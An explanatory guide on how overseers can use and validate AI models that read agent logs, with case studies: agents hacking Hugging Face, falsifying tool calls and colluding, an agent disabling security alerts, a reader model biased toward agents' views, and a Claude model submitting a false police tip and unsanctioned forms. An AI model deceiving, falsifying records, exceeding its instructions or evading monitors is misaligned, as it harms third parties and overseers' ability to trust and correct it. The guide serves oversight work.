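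An AI model interpreting the records needs the agent's instructions from the start. OpenAI describes an agent that disabled security alerts because its user had told it not to send Slack messages. The agent had taken this to include notifications from the monitoring system. A model given only the actions might report sabotage. Given the instruction as well, it could recognise a misunderstanding, although the alerts would need to be turned back on in either case.

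Instructions can also contain false information. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the prompt included a false statement that the agent had no internet access. A reader who trusts that statement starts with the agent's mistaken belief, so someone should check such statements with whoever set up the environment.

The instructions given to an AI model that reads records can also cause it to miss problems. Anthropic tested a classifier from Claude Code, its programming tool, that blocks dangerous actions before they run. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's. Anthropic thinks this may be because the classifier had instructions to allow the normal activities of a hacking exercise, and the internal model's run looked unusually like one.

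Another Anthropic experiment bears on how much context a reader should have. The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the result of each tool call from the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such evidence in only three cases, or about 1% of its actions. The model could recognise the evidence, but earlier parts of the run had biased how it read each new piece.

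A model can't interpret messages in isolation, although reading every item that way would avoid this bias. "All clear, go ahead" makes sense only alongside Dana's question about the list and Omar's question about bay 4. The model should therefore see the thread as the recipients saw it, and see the agent's commentary on the thread only in the second reading.

### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR and Redwood researchers Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give an unusually detailed account of using a model to read records. They examined how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, spending six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits.

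The records included about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. A person would need about 50 hours to read a million tokens, which is roughly 750,000 words. The records also included 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board. Most of these entries were fragments, and the analysis identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages among them.

The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to do most of the reading. OpenAI's misuse filters interfered at first, presumably because the records were full of hacking, so OpenAI let the investigators use the model without them. The model went through the transcripts twelve times, looking for a different behaviour each time, such as attempts to deceive people. For each stretch of transcript, it listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other copies of the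 model then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of others, and wrote reports.

A model can easily produce more analysis than its overseers can read. The reports ran to well over a thousand pages. The investigators read many messages and selected parts of transcripts themselves, but they didn't have time to make much use of the latest results from three of the twelve searches.

The analysis used about $400,000 in credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript. At that price, reading 9.2 million transcripts would cost about $2.8 billion. Anthropic's second stage therefore probably examined each transcript much less closely, although many of its transcripts may have been much shorter.

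#### Gaps in the records

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had happened to see the time, for example by checking the date on its computer, and estimated the times of the actions in between. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times and estimated each from its neighbours. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off.

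Known times tend to be close together, so this test mostly covered the easy parts of the transcripts. The investigators also asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions. Their estimates were within a few minutes of the true times, but they warn that some estimates near the start or end of a transcript could be off by hours. An error of that size could place an answer before its question and change what the answer appears to mean.

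Sampling revealed a larger gap in the transcripts. The investigators first worked with about 285 transcripts, most of which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. They took a random sample of messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They could trace only three of the 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and concluded that the set contained roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

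OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simpler search for any agent that had used the board. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that produced them, and six more to a probable author. They estimate they had a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. Without the first sample, they might have based their conclusions on less than a third of the board's activity.

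At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, also contained tool calls that agents had falsified. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but couldn't rule out subtler cases. An early search for deception had missed the falsified entries, and a later search designed to find them still missed some. When an entry describes an outbound request, investigators can check it against a log that the agent can't alter.

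#### Errors by the reader

Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would mostly have avoided. It left a large amount of data out of an early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, sorted the board's messages by project. It did not reliably distinguish attempts to alter transcripts from attempts to trick the scoring program directly, so the investigators merged the two categories.

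GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, and had given it a harmless-sounding description. The model's report did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second copy of the model reviewed the report and flagged it as possibly too harsh, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. This review made the interpretation worse, because it treated the attackers' agreement as permission.

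A more basic objection to using GPT-5.6 Sol to interpret the records is that about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They saw no specific case in which the model lied in its analysis, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed one. They also worry that reading about so much collusion could have made the model more likely to collude. Dishonest analysis is a plausible risk, since Anthropic's case studies of misaligned behaviour include an agent that mislabelled a transcript.

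A model from another developer would have been more independent, but using one would probably have meant sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor, which OpenAI might not have allowed. Anthropic's scan has the same weakness, because it used Claude to read the transcripts of Claude models.

Wijk and colleagues still think the model was worth using, because nobody could have done a similar investigation by hand in the time available. Their most reliable results seem to be those they could check against something other than the model's output, such as the 20 known times and the 100 traced messages. Their descriptions of what agents were trying to do are less certain, because they had no such check and the model had often chosen which passages they read.

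Anthropic similarly has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in absolute rates when models grade its experiments, because a grader that is too strict will usually be too strict in both conditions. The rise from 1% to 50% when Anthropic removed the agent's reasoning is therefore stronger evidence than either figure alone.

### Testing a model before relying on it

An organisation that wants a model to interpret its request log should first measure how often the model is wrong. One way is to draw a random sample of messages, such as 300 of those that passed the filter, and have two people answer the same questions as the model about each one. They should not see the model's answers or each other's. A third person can settle their disagreements.

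The labels should include "can't tell from the records". Without that option, both the people and the model will have to guess when the records are unclear, and the test will count lucky guesses as correct.

The two people's agreement shows how clear the question is. Suppose they have to decide whether each of the 300 messages committed the company to anything. Both answer yes for 30 messages and no for 240, and they disagree about the other 30, with each person giving half of the extra yes answers. They agree 90% of the time. But each answers yes for 15% of the messages, so two people who answered at random at that rate would agree on 0.15² + 0.85², or 74.5%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

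κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. At 0.61, the people agree fairly well but often differ about the messages that matter, so the organisation should probably define "committed" more clearly before it attributes errors to the model.

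The judgement of two people reading the same log is a good standard for checking a model's account of what a message meant, but a poor one for checking its audience or consequences. Both people might assume that an email with a 202 response had arrived, and the model would be marked correct for agreeing with them. To test the model's answers about audience and consequences, the organisation needs membership records, delivery logs and payment records. The labellers should use these to find out what happened, then decide whether the model could have known it from the evidence it had.

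The organisation should calculate the error rates for meaning, audience and consequence separately. In this invented example, a model answered all three questions about 300 messages:

| Question | Records gave an answer | Model got it wrong | Records gave no answer | Model answered anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did the message mean? | 270 | 22 (8%) | 30 | 12 (40%) |
| Who could read it? | 180 | 9 (5%) | 120 | 78 (65%) |
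| What did it cause? | 120 | 6 (5%) | 180 | 126 (70%) |

The model was right 94% of the time on questions that the records could answer, but it also gave a definite answer to 216 of the 330 questions that they couldn't. An overseer could rely on this model for a first reading of what a message meant, but it would be unsafe to rely on its statements about consequences without checking the system of record.

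#### Messages that the model did not flag

Checking only the flagged messages reveals false alarms but not missed problems, so people should also read a random sample of the discarded messages. If they find no problems in a sample of n messages, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate of problems among the discarded messages is below 3 ÷ n.

In the staged review above, the first model discards 3,880 messages a day. If people read 300 of them and find nothing, the rate of missed problems could still be as high as 1%, or about 39 a day, which is more than the 30 messages flagged for them to read. If they read 50 discarded messages a day for 60 days and find nothing, that upper limit falls to 0.1%, or about four a day. The 96,000 requests that the filter discards need a separate sample.

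Random samples rarely contain the most serious cases, so the organisation should also plant some. It can use test accounts to send messages that accept a price without permission or copy in an outsider, and count how many the model flags. It can then add an innocent-sounding explanation to each record and repeat the test. If the model flags far fewer, such explanations can mislead it, as they did Anthropic's monitor. The organisation should also test different wordings of the question it asks the model, since Anthropic found that models answered "What's going on?" and "Are you connected to the real internet?" differently.

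The model should quote the part of the record that supports each claim and give the request's identifier. An ordinary program can then check that the quoted words appear in the record of that request. This would catch some invented evidence, although it can't show that the model understood the words correctly.

The error rates apply only to the model, instructions and kind of messages used in the test. OpenAI notes that changes in users, tasks and settings make it harder to compare models using observations from real work. The same changes can make an old validation misleading. If a company's agents start negotiating with suppliers after a year of booking meetings, the company should repeat the test with negotiation messages, even if the model reading them hasn't changed.

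## Writing an account an overseer can judge, worked on a false police tip

The false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to Philadelphia's police in July 2026 is a good case for practicing how to write an account for an overseer. The message was short, its text is public, and the company and the police described it in ways that sound incompatible.

### What happened on 18 July

Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to work on randomly selected web pages. The model had to come up with a task that someone might do on each page and then carry it out. One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia's police collect information about unsolved killings. At 11:27 p.m. local time, the model filled in and submitted the site's tip form.

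The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the tip, in which the model claims to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, around the time of the killing, and asks the police to get in touch if this is relevant. A language model can't have seen anyone on a street. Search Engine Journal also points out that the page didn't describe a suspect, so there was no description to match. The model left the optional name and contact fields blank, so the police had no way to reply.

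Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days later. It told the police on 7 October and met them the next day, according to the police statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to* (2026). UA.News' *Claude sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip* and ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026) date the notification to 8 October, perhaps because they used the date of the meeting. The "two-month delay" that the police complained about includes 72 days when Anthropic didn't know about the tip and another nine when it knew but hadn't told them.

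The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that police, once told about the submission, found it in the website's tip records, marked as spam. UA.News, citing Ars Technica, explains that the form generates an email, which had gone to a spam folder where nobody reviewed it. The tip therefore never reached the department's Real-Time Crime Center, which would have considered it for investigation.

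### What each record can establish

Neither Anthropic nor the police have released a network log of the submission. A decrypting proxy that kept one-line entries might have recorded something like this (the path, the seconds and the status code are invented):

```
2026-07-19  03:27:08  POST  https://phillyunsolvedmurders.com/tips  200
```

The entry is dated 19 July because many logs use Coordinated Universal Time, which is four hours ahead of Philadelphia in summer. An investigator who searched such a log for 18 July would miss the entry.

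| | Request log (reconstruction) | Decoded form | Transcript | Police records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Something went to a form on a site about unsolved murders | The writer claims to have seen someone and offers to talk | The model was performing an example task, and the page described no suspect | The tip appeared to come from a person who might know something |
| Audience | The site's domain name | No named reader; no contact details for the sender | Whatever the page told visitors about who reads tips | The tip was in the site's records and a spam folder, and the Real-Time Crime Center didn't get it |
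| Consequence | The site returned a success code | Nothing | Whatever page the site displayed afterwards | A filter marked the tip as spam, and the police found no sign of a breach |

Only the police's records can show what the submission led to. Websites usually display a thank-you page after someone submits a form, and this one may have done so even though the email went to the spam folder. An interpreter who had the log and the transcript but didn't contact the police could therefore have reported that the police had received the tip.

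The model may have left the fields blank and given no name because its instructions, which are in the transcript, told it never to enter personal data. That would also explain why it asked for a call back without saying whom to call. The account should label this explanation as a guess about the model's behaviour. Someone who read only the form would probably imagine a nervous witness who wanted to stay anonymous.

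### Two readings of the tip

Anthropic concluded from the transcript that Claude had "only been producing example content for the task" and wasn't trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal, according to a CBS News passage reproduced in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026). The police objected to an AI system presenting made-up information "as though it came from a person with knowledge of a homicide".

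Anthropic bases its reading on the task and the instructions. The model would not have done better at the task if a detective had believed the tip, so it had no obvious reason to deceive anyone. Anthropic says its view may change with further analysis. According to a Russian report, *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026), the company also cautions that a model's own explanations can't reliably establish its motives. Anthropic also designed the test, so it has an interest in how people interpret the result.

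The police interpreted the tip from its wording and from where the model submitted it. Anyone who opened a witness form and found a first-person claim to have seen someone would take it as a witness statement. The police didn't need to know what the model was trying to do, and learning its motives later wouldn't change their interpretation.

Both descriptions can be true, as with the "All clear" post in the warehouse channel. Anthropic described the agent's aim, and the police described what a recipient could reasonably understand.

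"Example content" explains the wording of the tip better than the decision to send it, since the model could have written a sample tip and left it in the form. But its task was to perform tasks as well as invent them, and Anthropic acknowledges that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". They did forbid the model to submit "anything destructive". A person might well consider a false murder tip destructive, so whether the model broke its instructions depends on the meaning of "destructive", which it had to interpret for itself.

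The model may also have been reckless. In its September assessment of the earlier cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic identified recklessness as a recurring problem, meaning a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. If the model noted in the transcript that police would read the form, that would favour recklessness over an innocent exercise as the explanation. The lack of such a note would be only weak evidence against recklessness, because models can leave out considerations that influenced them.

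A third description does conflict with Anthropic's. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that the US government's new Super Intelligence Force described the incidents Anthropic disclosed as unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems. Fraud normally requires an intent to deceive, which Anthropic thinks the model lacked. But the officials were describing a group of incidents, including some in which models bypassed a fee for public data, and they may not have been thinking of the tip when they chose the word "fraudulent".

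### Other forms that reached real websites

Anthropic's report of 9 October described two other kinds of form submission. In one, an unreleased research model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident, so the model went to the real website and submitted the form there.

In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to fill in forms on a government website but stop before the final submission. It submitted them several times because it expected another confirmation page. An interpreter can partly check this explanation by looking at the button's label on the website, since "Continue" would support it and "Submit application" would not.

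It also matters whether the repeated submissions came from one run or several. The site's response to the first submission should have shown the model that no further page was coming, so the explanation would be weak for a second submission in the same run. ITmedia reports that Anthropic runs its evaluation tasks hundreds or thousands of times. If each submission came from a separate run, the model could have made the same mistake each time.

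The State Department separately confirmed that an Anthropic model had submitted 20 visa applications through its website. *Mô hình AI của Anthropic vượt giới hạn*, a Vietnamese report that relays the Washington Post, dates 19 of them to August and one to May. The department said that the applications were incomplete and unprocessed, and that the model had not compromised any of the department's systems.

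News reports disagree about the year of the 19 applications. PJ Media dates them to August 2025, while HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) date them to August 2026. Anthropic told the department more than a year later if the 2025 date is right, or about two months later if the 2026 date is right. The department's own records of the applications would show which year is correct.

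The visa applications may match the two cases in Anthropic's report. The single application in May would fit the research model that lost its practice copy, and the 19 in August would fit the model that kept expecting another page. But Anthropic did not name the agencies, and similar numbers are weak evidence, so an interpreter should present the match as a conjecture and ask the department or Anthropic to confirm it.

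| Submission | Instructions | What went wrong | Known consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police tip | Perform example tasks; no rule against submitting forms | The model sent invented content to a real tip line | A filter marked it as spam |
| Real form in place of a practice copy | Fill in the practice copy | The model went to the real site | Minimal, according to Anthropic |
| Forms that the model should have left unsent | Stop before the final submission | The model expected another page | Minimal, according to Anthropic |
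| Visa applications | Not public | Not public | The State Department did not process them |

All of these could appear in an access log as a POST to a form on a live website, but they need different remedies. Anthropic could have prevented the police tip with a clearer instruction. The model that misunderstood how a website worked already had a clear instruction, so clarifying it wouldn't have helped. A technical block on submitting forms to live sites would have stopped all of these submissions if it detected the requests.

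Anthropic has ended the automated test that produced the tip and cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its safeguards reliably catch such behaviour. Its new safeguards blocked all the reported cases when it tested them. As with Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts, success on known cases is only limited evidence about unfamiliar ones.

### The parts of an account

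An interpreter can organise an account for an overseer under seven headings. The first covers what the agent sent, quoted where possible, with the time and destination. If the message is long, the interpreter can quote the sentence that matters and attach the rest.

The account should next list the established facts, each with the supporting record that the interpreter consulted. Someone outside the Philadelphia police knows about the spam folder from the department's statement, so the account should cite the statement rather than the mail system.

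Inferences go under a separate heading, each with the name of whoever made it. An overseer can assess the claim "The model was not trying to deceive anyone" much more easily if they know that the model's developer inferred it from a transcript.

Under rival readings, the interpreter gives any other explanation that fits the established facts, along with the evidence that would favour it. The interpreter should leave out readings nobody has reason to believe, because a long list of remote possibilities can make a fairly clear case look uncertain.

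The account should list the unknowns next and, for each, name someone who could find the answer. An overseer who reads "We don't know whether detectives saw the tip" may think the inquiry is over, so it is better to write "The police can tell us whether detectives saw the tip", which lets the overseer know whom to ask.

The last two headings are what someone can still reverse, with any deadline, and what the overseer has to decide. The decision should be a specific question the overseer has the authority to answer. "Should we be worried about this?" is too vague, but the overseer can answer "May this test submit forms on live websites again?" with yes, no or a list of conditions.

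The whole account should fit on a page and have a date, because some of the unknowns will soon have answers. This version is for the executive at Anthropic who is responsible for the test, and uses what was public by 10 October 2026:

| Part | The false tip |
|---|---|
| What the agent sent | At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip about an unsolved murder on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com. It claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. It gave no name or contact details. |
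| Established facts | The claim was false: a model wrote it, and the page described no suspect (transcript). The instructions didn't forbid submitting forms (transcript). A filter marked the tip as spam and nobody forwarded it to investigators (police statement). |
| Inferences | The model was producing example content and had no aim to deceive (Anthropic's reviewers, from the transcript). It left out contact details because it had instructions not to enter personal data (the interpreter). |
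| Rival readings | The model recognised that police would read the tip and sent it anyway. Comments in the transcript about the form's readers would support this. On either reading, the tip looked like a witness's statement. |
| Unknowns | Did this test submit forms on other websites? Our engineers can search the remaining transcripts. Why did the filter mark the tip as spam? The police may be able to tell us. |
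| What someone can reverse | The police can label the tip as false in their records, so that nobody relies on it later. We can't make up for the 81 days before we told them. |
| Decision needed | May this test submit forms on live websites again, and if so, under what conditions? |

The first unknown is probably the most important. The test ran on randomly selected pages, so the model could have submitted forms on sites other than the police one. Other invented messages might have gone to a hospital or a small business with no spam filter and no idea that a model wrote them. *Mô hình AI của Anthropic vượt giới hạn* reports that Anthropic has not disclosed how many incidents it found, and quotes Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety group Nightingale Collective calling for a deeper investigation of the causes.

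The spam filter did the most to limit the harm, so it matters why it marked the tip as spam. If the blank contact fields triggered it, a similar tip with an invented phone number might have got through. The police also have people review tips before passing them on, and a reviewer might have noticed that the page described no suspect. But a reviewer might also have spent hours trying to find the witness.

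### The account on the day of discovery

On 28 September, Anthropic had the transcript but not the police's records. An account written that afternoon would have had the same first row and most of the same inferences. It would have differed mainly in its unknowns, the most urgent being whether detectives were already acting on the tip. Only the police could answer that, so the decision needed would have been who should call them, and when.

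ITmedia reports that Anthropic notified the police after completing a technical check. Anthropic may have needed the check to confirm that the form had been sent, but the police could have searched their records for the tip without knowing why the model sent it. An account with clearly marked gaps would have been enough for that notification. If detectives had been working on the case at the time, those nine days could have mattered more than a precise explanation of the cause.

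OpenAI has adopted a similar principle for publishing incidents. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* (2026), under the framework OpenAI introduced in September, it aims to publish reports even before it has fully established the cause or the remedy. Its first reports give separate dates for an incident and its discovery. One incident occurred on 18 July, the same day as the false tip, and OpenAI discovered it 22 days later. It discovered another after ten days.

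These intervals are much shorter than Anthropic's 72 days, but they don't show that OpenAI generally finds problems faster. Each company chose which incidents to disclose, and OpenAI says its reports shouldn't be used to measure how often such behaviour occurs. The separate dates still help an overseer see whether the delay was in discovery, which calls for better monitoring, or in notification, which calls for a faster decision about whom to tell.

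A company that waits until every row of an account is complete would also have trouble meeting the US notification requirement of 9 October, which calls for immediate disclosure. PJ Media notes that the officials' statement didn't specify any penalties for failing to report.

### How shorter versions mislead

An overseer who saw only the reconstructed log line could make opposite mistakes. They might dismiss it as an ordinary web form submission, since POST requests and 200 responses are among the most common entries in any log. Or they might notice the domain name, take the 200 as proof of delivery, and conclude that detectives had received a tip about a murder.

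Summaries in plain English can be just as misleading. "An AI lied to detectives about a murder" implies that the model's aim is known and that a detective read the tip. "A test form ended up in a spam folder, with no impact" is closer to what happened, but it omits the false claim. It could also lead an overseer to credit the company's safeguards for an outcome that depended on the recipient's spam filter.

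Press coverage of the tip contains subtler examples. UA.News introduces the tip by saying that the model had instructions not to submit forms. Those instructions came from the other Haiku 4.5 test, so a reader would wrongly conclude that the model had disobeyed. EconoTimes writes that a model filed "a fabricated homicide report", which sounds as though it reported a killing that never happened. The headline *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* refers to false denunciations, although the model sent only one tip and accused nobody.

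A phrase that is true in one sense can also mislead. The New York Times, as quoted in Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026), wrote that Anthropic's agents were "acting on their own" when they sent the tip and filled out the visa applications. No person appears to have approved the tip before it went out. But Anthropic had told the model to perform tasks on web pages, and a reader could easily take the phrase to mean that the model came up with the whole activity by itself.

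Before sending a summary to an overseer, the interpreter can go through it phrase by phrase and ask which record supports each one. "Homicide report" would fail this check against the text of the form, and "disobeyed" would fail it against the instructions. If the overseer has time for only two sentences, they could be these:

On 18 July, a Claude model submitted an invented witness statement through a Philadelphia police tip form. Anthropic had told the model to perform example tasks on web pages. The police say a spam filter kept the statement from investigators. Based on the transcript, Anthropic believes the model was not trying to deceive anyone.
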